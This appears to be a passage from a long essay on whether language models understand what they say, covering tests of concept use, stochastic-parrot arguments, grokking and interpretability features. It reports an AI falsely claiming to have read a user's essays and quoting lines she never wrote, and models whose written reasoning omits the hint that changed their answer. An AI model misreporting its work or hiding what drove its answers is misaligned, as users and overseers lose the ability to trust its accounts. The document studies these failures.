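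A model that can write a good definition may not recognise one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They were generally better at rejecting false definitions than at accepting correct ones, and when they rejected a correct definition, they usually cited faults it didn't have.

A model may also have the information it needs but not use it. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed box of cereal that contains weevils. A model might realise that she doesn't know about the weevils but still predict that she will put the box back. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, studied this kind of error in three fairly small open models. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what characters believed or knew 99.4 percent of the time,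 but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 percent of the time.

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. A score that far below guessing suggests that the model was following some other cue, perhaps the facts that the character didn't know. When the researchers added a reminder about the character's mental state, accuracy rose to 63.2 percent. Much of the original failure therefore came from not using the character's belief, although the model still made many mistakes with the reminder. Saxena and colleagues caution that such improvements don't prove that a model already had all the knowledge it needed.

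The best comparison with humans comes from mathematics. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, start from the idea that some skills depend on others, as solving quadratic equations depends on solving linear ones. They took 4,118 questions with answers from 18,066 students and identified which questions tested skills that other questions required. For each correct answer, they checked whether the same student or model had got all the prerequisite questions right.

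| | Questions answered correctly (percent) | Correct answers with all prerequisites also correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-80B, the best model | 92.5 | 48.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0 | 31.1 |

This bears on the keystone argument. We can infer basic skills from a student's success with advanced ones because students rarely have the advanced skills without the basic ones. These models often did, so if the result is right, they make mistakes where a teacher wouldn't expect them.

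One reason for caution is that a language model identified the skills each question tested, and it was right about 79 percent of the time in a sample the researchers checked. This probably doesn't matter much, because the gap was about the same size on the correctly labelled questions. It could be more serious that Cui and colleagues don't explain in their main text how they treated prerequisite questions a student had never attempted. If they left those questions out, students had fewer chances to fail than the models did.

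### Describing one method and using another

A model can also describe one method correctly but use another to get the right answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum's rough size, another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and you carry the 1.

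The model probably learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. Its training text contained many explanations of how to carry, so it learned to write them. Training also rewarded it for predicting the right sums, by whatever method its weights could carry out in one pass. Its explanation is reasonable evidence that it knows the school method, which it could use by writing out the digits, but it doesn't describe how the model got its answer.

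Similar doubts apply to a chain of thought, which is supposed to lead to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, also from 2025, Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 percent.

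Suppose a model chooses option A on a chemistry question, but chooses option B when given a hint, and writes a paragraph of chemistry in favour of B. Even if the paragraph uses every term correctly, it gives us little reason to think that the model chose B because of its grasp of chemistry, since the hint changed its answer.

Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from such results. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes the position stated in its title, while *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This seems right in some cases, because leaving something out is different from misreporting it. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option B first, and the reasoning it then writes might determine the answer. But the written reasoning would still omit an important part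 of why the model chose B.

A model's written reasoning probably reflects its real process more closely when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. On hard competition problems, accuracy collapsed when researchers replaced the written steps with filler, so the models were using those steps. On an easy question, a model can reach an answer in a single pass, and the reasoning it writes afterwards may have no effect on that answer.

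### A word without a definition

In Potemkin understanding, a model defines a concept well but applies it poorly. Researchers have also produced the reverse, in which a model can respond to a word correctly before anyone has defined it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, by training only the embedding of a made-up word. They paired requests containing the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", with replies that shared a trait, such as being one sentence long.

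They then compared the word with the model's own description of it, by measuring how far each moved the replies from the model's usual behaviour towards the training examples:

percentage of the gap closed = 100 × (new score − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

| What the training replies had in common | Made-up word | Model's own description |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 105 | 110 |
| One sentence long | 98 | 98 |
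| Flattering | 103 | 100 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 |
| Refusing to answer | 95 | 76 |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103 | 32 |
| Long | 36 | 39 |
| Average | 92 | 83 |

A figure above 100 means the replies went further than the training examples. For most of the words, the model's description worked almost as well as the word itself. The clearest exception was the word for replies full of "like". The model responded fully to that word, but its description closed only about a third of the gap, so it could use the word much better than it could explain it.

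This test measures whether a description has the right effect on a model, not whether a person would find it accurate. When asked for synonyms of the made-up word for one-sentence replies, Gemma produced "lack". Hewitt and colleagues thought this was a mistake until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" and its average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had no previous exposure to the made-up word, also gave much shorter replies when asked for a lack answer. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An English speaker told that the made-up word meant "lack" would not know that it called for a short reply.

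The made-up word in this experiment is closer to a new name for an old concept than to a new concept. Gemma could presumably already write short or flattering replies, and training changed only the word's embedding, so the embedding must have drawn on abilities the model already had. The model could still describe what the word meant without having read a definition, so it wasn't just repeating a memorised phrase. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* says that nobody has yet worked out when this kind of self-description succeeds, and suggests that success may be less likely when a concept isn't closely tied to particular words.

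### From a description to a word

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, asked language models to name things from their descriptions, mainly everyday objects. The model saw example descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had to supply "moon". Llama 3 70B gave exactly the expected word 79.5 percent of the time after one example and 89.5 percent after 24. The researchers found similar trends in 66 other open models, and larger models generally did better.

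Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" can fail to learn that B is A. A model that has read that the moon is Earth's natural satellite may therefore be unable to produce the word "moon" when given the description.

Xu and colleagues also gave the model a misleading example, which paired the description it would be asked to name with a wrong label, such as a random word or a capital letter. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the proper word instead. It had evidently inferred from the other examples that the task was to name what each description described, and this affected its answer more than the exact match in the prompt did. Scrambling the word order of a description made the model less accurate, so it wasn't relying only on which words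 were present.

These results are hard to explain by copying from the prompt. The model could still be parroting its training data, because the descriptions read like dictionary entries and Llama 3 had probably seen many similar ones. The model also only had to name the concept. A model that answers "haiku" when given "a Japanese poem of three lines" has identified the right concept, but it might still accept a limerick as an example of a haiku.

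## Why fluent answers do not settle whether a model understands

When a model answers "moon" to the description "Earth's natural satellite", someone can always object that it is only parroting. That objection can mean several things, and it is worth testing only if it rules out some possible result.

According to one view, a model answers correctly because a question's wording resembles its training text, regardless of what the question is about. If so, when someone alters a familiar problem so that it looks much the same but has a different answer, the model should tend to give the old answer. It should also do little better than guessing on a problem that resembles nothing in its training text.

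A stronger claim, the lookup version, is that the model has stored whole answers and retrieves them. The reference version is that a model's words aren't about anything, because nothing connects them to the world. Tests of what a model writes can count against the resemblance and lookup versions, but not against the reference version, which is compatible with perfect answers.

### The octopus and the parrot

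Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

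The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can't try them out, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It can still reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages, and A may be satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because a useful answer depends on connecting the words to real things.

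Behind the story is a definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people can use them to convey. Under their definition, to understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system trained on text alone can't learn meaning. They predict that it would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

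When Bender and Koller gave the bear request to GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Any leading chatbot now gives sensible advice about bears. This doesn't cleanly refute their argument, even though it looks like a failed prediction, because the argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that pictures, or exercises that mark how one text relates to another, could teach a system some meaning. Today's chatbots have had post-training, and many take in images. Their training text also includes plenty of advice about bears, which A and B had presumably never discussed.

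In a second thought experiment, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub is asked to run a program and give the output. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous because nothing in the training showed what any program does, and they think learning English from text alone is just as hopeless. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state the output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller reply that a model could use these tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

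This reply seems to assume what is in dispute. English text has equivalents of unit tests, such as questions followed by answers and recipes followed by complaints about how the dish turned out. Training a system is the way to find out whether it can learn to use them without special equipment.

The term "stochastic parrot", in which "stochastic" means that chance plays a part, comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, is mostly about the social and environmental harms of large models. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training text based on how likely they are to combine, but "without any reference to meaning". Bender says in a University of Washington article that such a model "has no idea what it's saying".

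*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* explains why a language model's output seems meaningful. People interpret any text by imagining who wrote it and what they meant, even when nobody wrote it. This is a good reason not to trust a first impression of a chatbot. But it can't explain why a model's answers are so often correct, because a wrong answer to a sum is still wrong however charitably someone reads it.

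The two papers use different kinds of evidence. The argument for the reference version is that training text contains only words. The evidence for the resemblance version comes from experiments on BERT, an early Google model. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added copies of the items with one part negated, because it had been relying on particular words that tended to appear with the right answer.

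### A machine that looks up its answers

Alan Turing proposed that a machine can think if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it can't tell it from a person. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that would pass without any intelligence of its own. Its makers would proceed as follows:

1. They list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour between a judge and a machine. The list is finite, because nobody can type more than so much in an hour.
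2. They keep only the conversations in which the machine's side is sensible.
3. They store these in the machine.
4. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and sends the next line.

The machine Block imagines could discuss grief or chess as well as a person can, but it only matches strings of characters. Any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who chose the conversations stored in it. Block concludes that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently. If he is right, no number of good answers can prove understanding.

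*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Some limits would certainly show up in behaviour. For example, a machine that stores one-hour conversations has nothing to say in the sixty-first minute. But its makers could have stored two-hour conversations, and it would be strange if this made the machine any more intelligent. Block's argument still seems to show that fluent behaviour doesn't prove intelligence. It gives much less reason to reject fluency as evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build his machine.

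### Why no real model is a table

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings of 20 words is

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

which is roughly the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are nonsense, so this exaggerates what a table would need. Suppose instead that only ten words could sensibly come next at each point. That leaves 10²⁰ strings. A training set of ten trillion words contains at most about 10¹³ different strings of 20 words, so the model could have seen no more than one in ten million of the sensible ones.

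The model could not store the rest either. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A table with 10²⁰ entries would need over six million times as much, even at one bit per entry, and many questions are longer than the 20 words assumed here.

Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity for this is limited and they also produce text found nowhere in their training data. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model usually proposed legal moves, even though Othello has far too many possible positions for it to have memorised them all. Looking up memorised text is therefore not how models answer in general, though it is sometimes how they reproduce a famous poem or answer a well-known exam question.

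This also weakens one of Bender and Koller's replies. They consider whether the octopus could keep up if it read enough messages, and answer that it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response, because people always have new things to say. That is true of a lookup table, but a short program for addition gives the right answer to infinitely many sums without storing any of them.

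A model must therefore compress its training text, and what it keeps might still be a store of associations. A link between "France", "capital" and "Paris" would be enough to answer the question in hundreds of wordings. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated sceptic who thinks that models can interpolate, handling cases close enough to their training examples, but can't extrapolate to cases unlike any of them. This view is close to the resemblance version. Counting strings can't refute it, because a compressed store could cover far more questions than the training text contains.

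### Why the results of tests are hard to read

How strongly an answer supports understanding depends on how likely the answer would be otherwise:

strength of evidence = P(answer | the model understands) / P(answer | the model is parroting)

An answer is no evidence either way if a model is equally likely to give it with or without understanding. A chatbot will almost certainly give a good explanation of why ice floats whether or not it understands, because its training text contains thousands of such explanations. Follow-up questions help less than they would with a student, since people have already answered most of the obvious ones online. Many published tests have the same problem, because their questions often end up in the training text of later models.

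The ratio is also useless if the meaning of "parroting" keeps expanding. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate using only separate collections of text in each language, without example translations. They admit that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding. That may be correct, but if every success is reclassified as not requiring understanding, the hypothesis no longer predicts anything. "Association" is especially easy to stretch. If it covers any relation a system has learned, including the relation between premises and what follows from them, then most of what people know is association too.

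A model's failures are also hard to interpret. Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Someone who understands division may still get a sum wrong when tired. With people, we have some idea of which mistakes are slips. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, so our sense of what counts as a slip may not apply to them. It may therefore be hard to tell whether models that defined a concept correctly in tests and then misapplied it lacked the concept or only slipped.

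### Altering familiar problems

A model's answer is better evidence of whether it understands a problem if the problem is a changed version of one it has probably seen. In a familiar trick question, for example, a kilogram of metal weighs the same as a kilogram of feathers. If the question is changed to compare one kilogram of metal with two of feathers, a model that relies on resemblance to the original will still say that they weigh the same. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of this kind.

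Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, did this more systematically with 279 of the hardest problems from a well-known set of competition questions. They made two new versions of each problem, one that the original method could still solve and one with a small change that made that method fail. On the problems that needed a new method, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Sometimes a model applied the familiar method without checking whether it still worked.

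The drop fits the resemblance version, but only for some of the problems. Both models still solved most of the altered ones, which they couldn't have done by repeating the old solution. The altered problems may also have been harder, which would lower anyone's score. Both models are old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

Results on unfamiliar tasks are also mixed. In the experiment on assembling letters into figures, several models beat the human average, although most of the items were new, and Gemini 3 Flash could usually multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. But in the 2026 study of mathematical skills, when the best model answered a question correctly, more than half the time it also got an easier question wrong that the same skill depends on. Resemblance to familiar text evidently still affects how well models do, but it can't fully explain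 their performance.

People are sensitive to irrelevant features too. Many accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, although it doesn't follow. The mistake is obvious when "lawns" replaces "roses". Millière and Buckner describe a study in which models made the same kind of error. Like people, they reasoned more accurately when the logical answer was also believable. Such errors alone don't show that models have no grasp of logic, because people who do have some grasp of it make them too.

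### Proofs that nobody had written

A better test is a problem whose answer isn't in the training text because nobody knows it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt.

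According to the Xena Project (November 2026), about 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. A checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so a passage that merely sounds like mathematics will fail. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. One wrong symbol can ruin an argument that otherwise reads well, so imitating good mathematical writing is a poor way to reach a correct proof.

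The model made progress on only about 9 percent of the problems it received, but that hardly weakens the evidence. If it had been putting phrases together based on how they usually combine, we would expect no long, correct proofs, even from 4,000 attempts. Choosing techniques that fit together requires keeping track of what follows from what, so the proofs count against the resemblance version even if they combine known techniques, as most human proofs do.

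So the lookup version can't explain these results, and neither can the resemblance version if it is meant to cover everything models do. The results are still consistent with a narrower claim, that a model may reason well in one subject and go by resemblance in another. Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee that the same model can tell a haiku from a limerick. Text also probably leaves out less about mathematics than about any other subject. Unlike the look of red, what matters about a prime number can all be written down, because it consists of how the number relates to other numbers.

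A valid proof doesn't refute the reference version either, because someone who holds that version can accept that the proof is valid and still deny that the model meant anything by it.

### Whether words need someone who means them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend a conclusion of this kind with a short argument:

1. What someone says has a literal meaning only if they have suitable intentions and beliefs about their words.
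2. Language models don't have them.
3. So what language models write is meaningless.

The intentions in the first premise don't have to be conscious. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine someone asking Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She thinks of the two places, remembers that the F train connects them, and says so. Her intention to communicate this consists in her thought explaining her words. Any other words she might have chosen would have expressed the same thought. They say a model has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult, only information about which tokens tend to go together. Because it picks among tokens partly at random, it may give inconsistent answers to the same question.

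They argue that the answers seem meaningful because we pretend they are. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell "A bat is stuck in the window", we would read it as a sentence, though the ant said nothing. They call the result ersatz meaning. It can be useful because we naturally choose the interpretation most likely to teach us something. If we ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, we take the word to mean the animals.

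The second premise is the weaker one. If an intention is just a thought that explains someone's words, whether models have intentions depends on what goes on inside them. When researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of "spider" with the one for "ant", its answer about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6. A state inside the model apparently explained what it wrote, but the experiment doesn't show whether that state was about spiders or only about the word.

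Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that what a model learns from text could only be about words. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the community's writing had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights, so what the words meant would have made no difference to the model. But it is hard to keep the patterns the same. If "bear" meant teapot, people would use the word differently, unless the meaning of every other word changed to compensate. It isn't obvious that any such language could describe the world we live in.

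Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, published before Hattiangadi and Schoubye's paper, gives a rival answer that rejects the first premise. He doubts that a model trained to predict text has meaningful mental states, but he thinks its sentences can still be meaningful because they belong to an existing language.

Grindrod develops this in two ways. The first starts from Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes producers, who deal with a person or thing directly and can add to what the community knows about it, from consumers, who only pick up that information. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, so we are all consumers of his name. Grindrod thinks that language models are consumers of every name they use. This concedes to the sceptics that models depend entirely on people for the connection between words and things.

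The other way uses Ruth Millikan's theory that a word survives because using it benefits both speakers and hearers. This history gives each use of the word its meaning, whatever is in the speaker's mind. On this theory, the ant's trail has no meaning, because its resemblance to English is a coincidence. A model's sentence does have meaning, because the model writes its words as a result of how people have used them.

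Evans himself thought that speakers must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, partly to settle which meaning of an ambiguous word they are using. Grindrod drops this requirement and mentions a proposal that later conversation can settle the meaning instead. On this proposal, if a chatbot writes "bat" and goes on to discuss caves, it meant the animal. Grindrod admits that the account needs more work to cover words like "that", since people often make clear what they mean by pointing.

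Grindrod's account fits better with how people treat what chatbots write. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had not opened. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word", and quoted lines she had never written. It is natural to call that answer false, and a meaningless string can't be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the answer was false only under the meaning we pretend it has, but this extra step seems unnecessary.

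Even if Grindrod is right, a model doesn't have to understand what it writes. Stone and Stojnić call meaning a low bar because, in their view, a sentence can be meaningful even if its producer has no mind.

People also produce meaningful sentences that they only half understand. In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and doesn't know which kind of bat they meant. She can still report that someone said a bat is stuck in the window, and what she reports depends on which kind the speaker meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such cases are rare for ambiguous words, but partial understanding in general is common. Plenty of people can say that a virus has mutated or that the central bank has raised rates but would struggle to explain what that involves. Parroting in this sense is a matter of degree and varies between concepts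 within the same speaker, and this is probably true of models too.

### Words for experience

ChatGPT also told Guinzburg that a line it wrongly attributed to her had "totally stuck" with it. People who discuss essays often write like this, so a model trained on their writing will too, whether or not a line can stick with it.

Talk of pain is harder to interpret because the training text contains many descriptions of pain by people who have felt it, including details that few others would think of, such as how a toothache seems worse at night. A model that has learned to predict such text can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. Both probabilities in the earlier ratio are therefore high, so the description is almost no evidence that the model feels pain. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. A student who has seen the marking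 scheme can produce the phrases that earn marks. Similarly, a system trained on human writing can reproduce the behaviour that we normally treat as a sign of feeling, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Research on animals mostly avoids this problem. Hermit crabs are less likely to abandon a shell after an electric shock if they prefer that kind of shell, which suggests that they weigh the shock against how much they want the shell. The crabs can't have learned this behaviour from descriptions of pain, although it doesn't prove that the shock hurts.

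New mathematics avoids the problem in a different way, because a computer can check a proof regardless of what produced it. Nobody has a comparable check for a report of pain. A chatbot's denial of pain is no more informative, since a company can train it to say it has no feelings.

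## What a model's internal representations show

Block's machine looks up its replies in a store of conversations. No conversation with it would reveal this, but looking inside would. Researchers can look inside a language model in a similar way, because they can read and change every number it computes. The clearest results come from arithmetic, where it is obvious how a lookup table would differ from a rule.

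### Adding hours on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. One way to answer such questions is to store a table with 144 entries, one for each pair of numbers from 1 to 12.

Another way is to turn the hour hand. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn of 360° plus 60°, or two o'clock. This method answers all 144 questions without storing any of the answers.

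Someone who could only ask questions could never tell the complete table from the rotation. But if 44 sums were missing from the table, it would have no answer to those, while the rotation would still work for them. Changing one entry in the table makes one answer wrong, while changing the size of an hour in the rotation from 30° to 40° makes all of them wrong.

### From memorised sums to a rule

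*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks that switch during training from memorising answers to calculating them with rotations. The networks learned addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 is 13 because 126 is one full turn plus 13. They were trained on examples of correct sums and were never given the rule.

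A network soon got all its training sums right but still did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After around 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz explain the method that the network learned. It places each number on a circle, with a cosine and a sine as its coordinates, and combines two numbers with the school formulas for adding angles:

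cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

Since a full turn leads back to the starting point, the network never has to subtract 113. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is roughly

score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers themselves, and each *k* stands for a circle that turns *k* times as fast as the slowest one. For 55 + 71, the slowest circle gives the right answer, 13, a score of 1, and gives 12 and 14 a score of 0.998. Faster circles separate neighbouring numbers better but also give some distant ones high scores. With *k* = 2, for example, 69 and 70 score almost as high as 13. The network adds up the scores from five circles, and only 13 scores high on all of them.

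To find out when the switch happened, the researchers tested the network at various points in training, first with the parts that performed the rotation disabled and then with only those parts kept. The network first memorised its examples, then built the rotation while it still had the memorised answers, and finally lost those answers. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in the last phase, but Nanda and colleagues found that the change behind it had built up gradually. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers had acted as noise, which hid how well the rotation already worked.

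The network lost its memorised answers because of a training method called weight decay, which penalises large weights:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The constant λ sets how strongly training penalises large weights. One rule for all the sums needs less total weight than thousands of separately stored answers, so training favours the rule once it works. Without this penalty, the networks did not grok.

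The network's performance on unseen sums had already shown that it no longer relied on memory alone, but finding out which rule it used required examining its internal workings. Networks can learn the same sums in qualitatively different ways depending on their training settings, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

Researchers can also look inside a network and miss the rule it uses. Networks that learned to multiply on such a clock seemed to use a much messier method, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them with mathematics suited to multiplication. The networks turn each number into a power of some fixed number and add the exponents, which is again a rotation. On a seven-hour clock, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1.

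These networks are tiny and only compute sums. They have a rule for addition, but they couldn't use it to work out how many plates to set for nine guests and five children, so by an inferential standard they have very little of the concept of addition.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz think that to understand something is to grasp how things are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models:

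1. **Concepts.** The model connects different descriptions of the same thing. "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "the orange bridge in SF" both activate one internal state.
2. **Facts.** The model connects these states to one another, so that activating the one for the Golden Gate Bridge also activates one for San Francisco.
3. **Principles.** The model replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure that produces them, as the network did with the clock.

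The second tier also covers facts that change. In Othello, one move can flip several discs to the other player's colour, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show whose disc is on a square. To test whether the small Othello model keeps track of the board, researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict what was on each of the 64 squares from the model's activations.

Simple probes failed to classify discs as black or white, but they almost perfectly classified them as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. When researchers altered the model's internal representation of a disc, the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was using this information.

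### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Features are the usual candidates for concepts in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) predicts that strengthening or suppressing a feature will change behaviour related to its concept.

Features are hard to find because a model represents more of them in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Researchers separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. They name each direction based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

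Templeton and colleagues used this method in 2024 to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz use this feature to illustrate four conditions that a feature should meet if we are to compare it with a human concept.

An internal representation of a concept should respond to many different descriptions of the same thing. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, became active for phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", for mentions of the bridge in other languages and for pictures of it.

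A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should also respond to little else. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would have passed the first test too. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was sometimes weakly active for similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco, but it reached its highest levels only for the Golden Gate Bridge itself.

The feature should cause the relevant behaviour. The researchers tested this by steering, or setting a feature's strength by hand while the model runs. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, Claude replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and cables. With the feature at its normal strength, Claude said it had no physical form. This shows that the feature can control what the model writes, but such an extreme setting is weaker evidence of what the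 feature does in ordinary use. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in J-space was a less extreme test.

Finally, it should be possible to apply the concept wrongly, by a standard that doesn't depend on what seems right to the model. Claude was obviously wrong to call itself a bridge. Beckmann and Queloz give two possible grounds for calling this a mistake: people can correct the model, and training selected the feature for tracking this bridge, so activating it for something else is an error. But researchers forced this error on the model, which makes it a poor example. A more convincing one would be the feature becoming strongly active for another orange bridge without any interference.

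The feature therefore meets the first three conditions fairly well, and the last one if we accept either account of error. But the bridge is an easy case, because it is a single named object with no borderline examples.

In 2025, Tarng and colleagues described a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)" and to code that draws eyes. Associations between neighbouring words would not easily produce this, since colons seldom have anything to do with eyes.

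In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for the more abstract concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used pairs of similarly structured texts, only one of which contained the concept. In one pair, Jake says he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah says she needs her followers to see something. The probes scored well above chance at every layer of Llama-3-8B except the initial embedding. They could be accurate with fewer than 80 adjustable numbers, so they are unlikely to have computed the concepts themselves. But a probe alone can't show that the model uses the information it detects.

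### When an internal state represents something

Philosophers have tried to say what else a state needs, besides carrying information, to represent something. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient:

1. The state carries information about the thing.
2. The system can use that information.
3. Using it makes possible behaviour towards the thing that holds up when circumstances change a little.
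4. The state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

The first condition has a standard mathematical definition. The information that a state *R* carries about a thing *z* is the amount by which knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *z*, where *H* measures uncertainty:

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*)

A representation must carry information about what it represents, but this condition is easy to satisfy, so the other conditions matter. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A visitor who finds her way with the map uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets but not the ink.

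Yetman argues that some of what language models do depends on representations in this sense, but he leaves open whether they represent the world or only features of text. Williams (2025) examines that question in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He starts from the observation that a model's states can be arranged like the things people use words for, as some models' states for colour words partly are. A model might be relying on this match with the colours, or it might be relying on how people use colour words, in which case the match is a side effect.

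Williams holds that an arrangement inside a model represents things only if the model's processing is sensitive to the arrangement and the model's success depends on how closely the arrangement matches those things. He borrows an example from Nicholas Shea in which a person's neurons differ slightly in hue, in a pattern that happens to match something in the person's surroundings. The pattern would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to the hue of neurons.

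Researchers need cases where the facts and the word statistics point to different answers to separate the two explanations. For example, Australia may appear in text with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could shift the model's internal arrangement towards the real capitals, or towards the word statistics, and see which shift improves its answers more.

In a 2023 experiment that Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues moved a model's internal state for a city further from, or closer to, the city's true location. Moving it further away made the model much worse at naming the city's country, while moving it closer helped only slightly. But they didn't make a similar change based on word statistics, so they can't rule those out as the explanation.

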